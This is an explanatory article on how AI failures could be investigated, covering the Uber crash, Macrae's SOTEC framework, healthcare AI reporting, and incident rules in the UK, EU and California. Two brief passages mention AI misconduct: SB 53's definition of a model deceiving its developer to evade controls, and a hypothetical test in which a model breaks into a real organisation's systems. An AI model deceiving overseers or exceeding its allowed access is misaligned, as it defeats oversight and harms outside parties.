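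### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had removed the one-second delay, and its software now kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

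The NTSB's final report had only one recommendation left for Uber, which was to finish setting up its safety management system. Investigators had told Uber about problems as they found them, which may have helped the company improve. But Uber may also have changed because its test car had killed someone, because it had lost permission to test in Arizona, or because of an outside review it had commissioned, so it is hard to say how much the investigation achieved.

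Governments responded unevenly. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing and to check whether their safeguards were adequate. The regulator promised to review the recommendations carefully, and added that every vehicle then on the road needed a fully attentive operator. Insurance Journal reported that Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, accused the regulator of failing to regulate properly. Arizona had not changed its testing rules by the time the NTSB published its report. Pennsylvania had issued new guidance 16 months before the report, and its officials said the crash had strongly influenced that guidance.

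Tesla is the more worrying case. In 2016, one of its cars drove under the side of a truck in a fatal crash while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. By Macrae's account, Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations the NTSB made afterward. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot crashed in almost the same way, again fatally. Macrae suggests this may be a case of "insensitivity to experience", one of his epistemic patterns.

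### Seven building blocks, but no AI agency

Macrae's paper ends with seven building blocks for learning from AI failures. The first, system transparency, usually means being able to see what an AI system is doing and why, but Macrae extends it to the decisions of the people and companies around the system. Event recording covers "black boxes" in the machines, routine monitoring, and ways for staff and the public to report small mishaps without punishment. Data access would let investigators and other companies use those records, which would require common technical standards and legal protection for the people who share them.

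Macrae wants risk professionals with the authority to halt operations, an authority Uber's staff reportedly lacked. Safety governance means setting clear safety goals and having management systems and regulators to check progress towards them. In a learning culture, people can raise problems without fear of unfair blame.

Macrae comes closest to proposing an AI accident investigator in the remaining block, systemic investigation. He asks for investigative capacity "both within individual organizations" and "across entire sectors". Expert investigators would examine everything from the design of a machine learning model to the company's culture. They would work under the same no-blame rule as in healthcare and would need protection from commercial pressure.

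The paper does not contain a design for a single AI agency, and neither does the 2021 essay or Macrae's later study of healthcare AI. Investigation by sector could mean that the NTSB handles cars and HSSIB handles diagnostic software. That would use existing investigators, but it could leave nobody responsible for investigating harm caused by a general-purpose chatbot outside any regulated industry.

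Investigators inside companies lack the independence that Macrae demanded for the NHS. In aviation, airline staff study small mishaps, but a national agency investigates crashes. A similar division could work for AI, although Macrae does not say which incidents companies should investigate themselves.

### Black boxes for robots

The Uber investigation was unusually rich in data, but the NTSB relied on Uber for most of it. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's recorders, which held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, but the record of how the software had classified Herzberg came from Uber.

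Macrae also co-wrote a 2021 book chapter on robot accident investigation with the roboticist Alan Winfield, the computer scientist Marina Jirotka and others. Winfield and Jirotka had earlier argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

RoboTIPS, a research project on robots that interact with people, has built a data recorder for robots. Grieman explains in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* that it stores everything the robot acts on, such as sound, images or even brain activity, and what the robot then does. If a care robot ignored a frail person who had fallen and was calling for help, the record could help investigators tell whether a noisy fan had drowned out the call or the robot had picked up the words but misinterpreted them.

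The RoboTIPS team was testing the recorder in laboratories and staged accidents, though Grieman gives no results. She notes that somebody still has to interpret the data. A recorder inside a robot would not show why a manager had cut the number of carers on duty, so investigators would still need to interview people and read company documents.

### Trying the framework in healthcare

Macrae next tried SOTEC outside transport. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) reports 40 interviews he carried out between August 2019 and August 2021 with 35 people working on healthcare AI in England. Seventeen were regulators or national standard-setters, and the rest were mostly developers, clinicians and healthcare managers. He sorted their answers using the SOTEC patterns and created new ones where none fitted.

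Macrae added two patterns. "Embedded biases" arise when developers train software on records of unequal care and the software repeats the inequality. "Functionality hype" means exaggerated claims about what a product can do, which may make staff less careful. It replaced "existential pressure", the fear of corporate collapse he had found at Uber, because that fear was not prominent in the interviews.

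Some of the interviews suggest that medical AI will be harder to investigate than a car. One regulator pointed out that if software learns from every patient, its design could change each time. An investigator would then need to recover the exact version in use when the failure happened. A developer warned that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong. This undermines the common safeguard of passing a case to a doctor when the software is unsure, and a log of confidence scores may show nothing unusual before a serious error. Interviewees thought failures were inevitable, but there was little detailed guidance on how to identify or investigate them.

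Macrae also paired every risk with a source of resilience, something that helps a system cope when things go wrong. Software that needs constant human supervision creates a "vigilance dependency". A hospital could instead use AI to check scans that a person has already read, which one manager had wanted from the start. A hospital that relies on AI can also keep enough skilled staff to do the work if the software fails.

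The study is only a modest test of SOTEC. Macrae started with its categories and, unsurprisingly, found most of them again. His additions are more informative, because they show that a framework built from one car crash had missed bias, a major worry in healthcare. The interviews also drew on people's experience of developing, using and regulating AI rather than on investigations of actual accidents.

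### Rehearsing an investigation

One way to study AI accidents before many have happened is to investigate imaginary ones. Macrae had already argued for rehearsing investigations of ordinary medical incidents. In *Imitating incidents*, he notes that air accident investigators train on mock inquiries lasting several weeks, in which they examine wreckage and handle media interviews. He wanted hospitals to do something similar, with actors playing patients, relatives and staff. He also wanted teams to re-enact real incidents where they had happened, as investigators did after someone accidentally injected a patient with the disinfectant chlorhexidine during a leg scan, which led to an amputation. The re-enactment revealed common problems in how people worked with their equipment and surroundings, and possible solutions.

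He then applied the idea to AI in a project with the University of York. The University of Nottingham's *Autonomous incidents* dates it to 2023 and 2024 and names the CQC as a partner. According to the University of York's *Autonomous incidents*, the team planned to work in four stages:

1. Invent a major failure, such as screening software that misses a diagnosis in many patients, and map its possible causes.
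2. Identify the warning signs that people should have reported, and the data that developers, hospitals, regulators and investigators would each need.
3. Simulate the whole investigation, from start to finish, at every level of the health system.
4. Use the results to define the jobs, rules and organisations needed to learn from real failures.

The simulation could have revealed practical problems that are easy to miss on paper, such as a developer refusing to release data or two regulators each expecting the other to lead. But the progress York describes stops before the third stage. The team had chosen medical imaging and was working with regulators and clinicians on the details of the imaginary failure. York reports no findings from the mock investigation.

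## How does investigation fit with AI incident databases, reporting rules and regulators?

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can investigate it. Learning from AI failures requires three jobs, which different organisations usually do: recording many incidents, notifying an authority that can act, and investigating a few cases in depth.

| | Recording | Notifying | Investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
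| What people collect | Short accounts of many incidents, often from the press | The facts that a law or a form asks for | Interviews, internal documents, data logs and physical evidence |
| Who has access | Usually anyone | Mainly the authority | The investigators, who publish a final report |
| What they can conclude | That a kind of failure happens, and has happened before | Whether a product needs a warning, a fix or a penalty | Why a failure happened and what might prevent another |

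### What a database can show

Macrae cites the AI Incident Database as an example of event recording, one of his seven building blocks. Its founder, Sean McGregor, described it in a 2020 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He argued that AI companies repeat one another's mistakes because, unlike aviation, they have no collective memory of their failures. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The database held more than 1,000 reports in 2020 and passed 1,000 separate incidents in 2025.

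A developer planning a product can search an AI incident database for similar products that have already failed. But the number of incidents recorded depends on what journalists cover, and nobody knows how many times people used each system without trouble. A rising total could mean more failures, more use or more press interest.

The database's editors also can't make a company hand anything over. Newspapers reported Elaine Herzberg's death within hours, but it took Uber's own data to show that its software kept discarding her past positions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan make the same point about AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They write that public reports leave out the logs and other sensitive records that could explain why an agent did something harmful, and they recommend that developers keep such records and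 give them to investigators on request.

A database could still help an investigator choose cases, which HSIB at first did partly on hunches.

### AI note-taking in English hospitals

Ambient voice technology transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical notes or a letter. The NHS is adopting it quickly. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that NHS Midlands has bought one company's product for 1,239 GP practices and 15 hospital and community trusts.

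Mistakes in these notes may be hard to spot. If the software leaves out a symptom, another doctor may rely on the note months later. If this harms the patient, people may not connect the harm with the software. A database built from news stories would probably miss most such cases.

Staff can notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, through its Yellow Card scheme. HSJ (2026) found that the MHRA had received only five reports about these products in the 12 months to the start of May. The reports concerned incorrect information, files that did not save properly, and patients' consent.

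Obstacles to reporting are a more likely explanation for there being only five reports than software that rarely fails. HSJ searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 suppliers on the NHS's register, and the site recognised only three. The MHRA replied that people could use a separate form, and later added the other 20. Hugh Harvey, founder of the health technology consultancy Hardian Health, told HSJ that people underuse the scheme partly because they don't know about it and find reporting a nuisance.

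There is also a legal gap. In August 2026, the MHRA confirmed in guidance that it does not regulate some of these products as medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Two products could therefore make the same mistake while only one counts as a medical device.

HSSIB opened an investigation that same month, after national bodies and others had raised possible risks. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting the technology faster than people are learning how safe it is, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to reveal new risks reliably. HSSIB wants to find out how the technology has harmed or might harm patients, what the risks are, and who is accountable for its safety, locally and nationally. It expects to report in summer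 2027.

HSSIB investigators can ask questions that a Yellow Card form can't cover, such as why a doctor signed a note without reading it, or whether managers had already filled the time the software was supposed to save. Staff can answer under "safe space" rules, which generally protect what they tell investigators from disclosure. HSSIB also investigated without waiting for a disaster, as Macrae wants investigators to do.

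But the investigation covers only adult acute hospitals. HSJ reported that GPs already use the technology widely, while hospitals were still running what suppliers called pilots. Because so few people report problems, HSSIB will find it hard to say how common any of them are. It plans to use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general but doesn't name it, so any connection with Macrae's SOTEC is unclear.

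### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. People who gave it evidence complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and low awareness of Yellow Card, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026). About 65% of respondents wanted more monitoring of products after they go on sale.

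The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describe several that bear on incidents:

- The public should be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including any adverse incidents.
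- The MHRA should introduce ways to identify AI devices in use and the version of each one.
- There should be more regular reports on how devices perform, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance or new risks.
- The Yellow Card scheme should improve, and manufacturers that break the law should face fines.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA also invited applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. That phase will focus on monitoring devices already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

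These changes would mainly improve recording and notification. Better version records would also help investigators, since Macrae's interviewees warned that an AI product's design might change between a failure and the inquiry. Stronger fines could make manufacturers report more, but they also give company staff a reason to be careful about what they tell the MHRA, which makes a separate investigator more useful.

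In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), Benneyworth welcomed the report and said her investigators would consider it as their work on note-taking progressed. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, was more guarded, saying the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

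### Three inquiries into one car crash

Britain has gone further with self-driving vehicles. In June 2022 the transport consultancy TRL proposed an independent investigator for them in a report for the Department for Transport. Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, describe three inquiries that might follow a single crash:

- The police would look for offences by human drivers.
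- A regulator would check whether the vehicle had met the conditions of its approval, and could impose sanctions. It would rely mainly on evidence from the manufacturer and operator, and could not collect its own at the scene.
- An independent authority would look for causes without assigning blame. It could gather evidence at the scene, obtain vehicle data and conduct interviews.

At first, the independent authority would examine every collision reported to the police, including those that only damaged property. As the number of vehicles grew, it would spend more time looking for patterns across incidents, including near misses. This avoids the problem of numbers that MPs had raised about the NHS, at least while few such vehicles are on the road.

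Arnold and Perren favour AcciMap for the analysis, a chart that links decisions and events at every level, from the vehicle and the road up to regulators and international standards bodies. They cite a 2019 review in which Stanton compared eight methods using the Uber crash and recommended AcciMap. Like SOTEC, AcciMap stops investigators from settling on the driver as the cause. It also shows how one event influenced another, which is hard to see in a list of 24 patterns.

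Arnold and Perren's proposal separates learning from punishment less strictly than Macrae's. They say the final report should not aim to support legal or regulatory action. But they also expect the regulator to ask for an independent investigation when it proposes to stop a vehicle from operating, and they argue that manufacturers would trust sanctions that came from a blame-free inquiry. An engineer who knew this could reasonably see the investigator as part of enforcement.

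Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary appoints inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. They have legal powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. This is close to what Macrae wants, but the Transport Secretary also authorises the vehicles, so the inspectors' independence will depend on how freely they can criticise their own department. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

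### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

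Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had a separate duty to track serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but the office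 must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

Neither law creates an independent, no-blame investigator or gives engineers a protected way to explain what went wrong. In the EU, the company investigates its own incident and a regulator can check its work. In California, the office receives reports and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under both laws, governments should still learn about failures that companies would otherwise keep private.

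### When a developer investigates itself

When a general-purpose AI system fails, the fullest account may come from the company that built it. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in what should be a simulation, but someone connects the test to the internet by mistake and the model breaks into a real organisation's systems.

The developer could use its own logs to find out how the mistake happened and whether the model continued despite signs that its target was real.

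An outside team would struggle to do this without the company's records and expertise. But a developer that sells the model and controls the findings is not independent in Macrae's sense. It may criticise the model's behaviour more readily than its own deadlines, staffing or management. An independent investigator could interview the people who set up and approved the test, as well as the organisation whose systems the model entered.

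If nobody was hurt, the break-in would probably not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Even after a much worse failure, no agency would take over the investigation from the developer the way the AAIB takes over from an airline after a crash.

### The case for an AI investigation board, and the objections

Proposals for a national AI board predate Macrae's work. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, modelled partly on the NTSB. TRL's plan also resembles Macrae's, but Arnold and Perren attribute it to Britain's transport investigators and to the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. Ezell and colleagues' 2025 paper draws on the same tradition of system safety, but it proposes a way to analyse incidents rather than a new agency. These similarities are stronger evidence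 that air accident investigation appeals to many people than that Macrae's version of it has spread.

One objection is that a board would duplicate the work of regulators. Arnold and Perren acknowledge that parallel inquiries could repeat tasks or lose evidence, and they propose giving each body a separate question to answer. That works for cars, where it is clear which regulator is responsible, but it is harder for a chatbot that one company supplies to hospitals, schools and banks. Such a chatbot is also the best argument for a board, because an investigator confined to one sector might never see that the same fault had appeared in the others.

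Companies may also resist handing over trade secrets. Arnold and Perren expect this problem and conclude that legislation will be needed to secure cooperation. Accident investigators already deal with it by demanding evidence and publishing only what readers need to understand the causes. A board without the power to demand evidence would have to rely on what the company chose to share.

AI systems also change quickly. Before investigators arrive, a manufacturer may have released a software update that fixes the fault or introduces a new one. Arnold and Perren want investigators to know which software version was running, and they want safeguards against altering the data. The EU's restriction on changing a system before reporting an incident serves a similar purpose. These measures preserve the evidence, but a report that takes a year may still describe a product nobody uses any more. Urgent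 bulletins like the AAIB's would help, and lessons about management and supervision should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Arnold and Perren note that the people who can interpret data from automated vehicles mostly work for developers or in research. They suggest that investigators partner with outside organisations, get help from the manufacturer, or hire and train their own experts. They prefer in-house experts for independence and warn that relying on the manufacturer could bias the findings, but they accept that recruitment may fail. An AI board would have to compete for experts with the companies it investigated.
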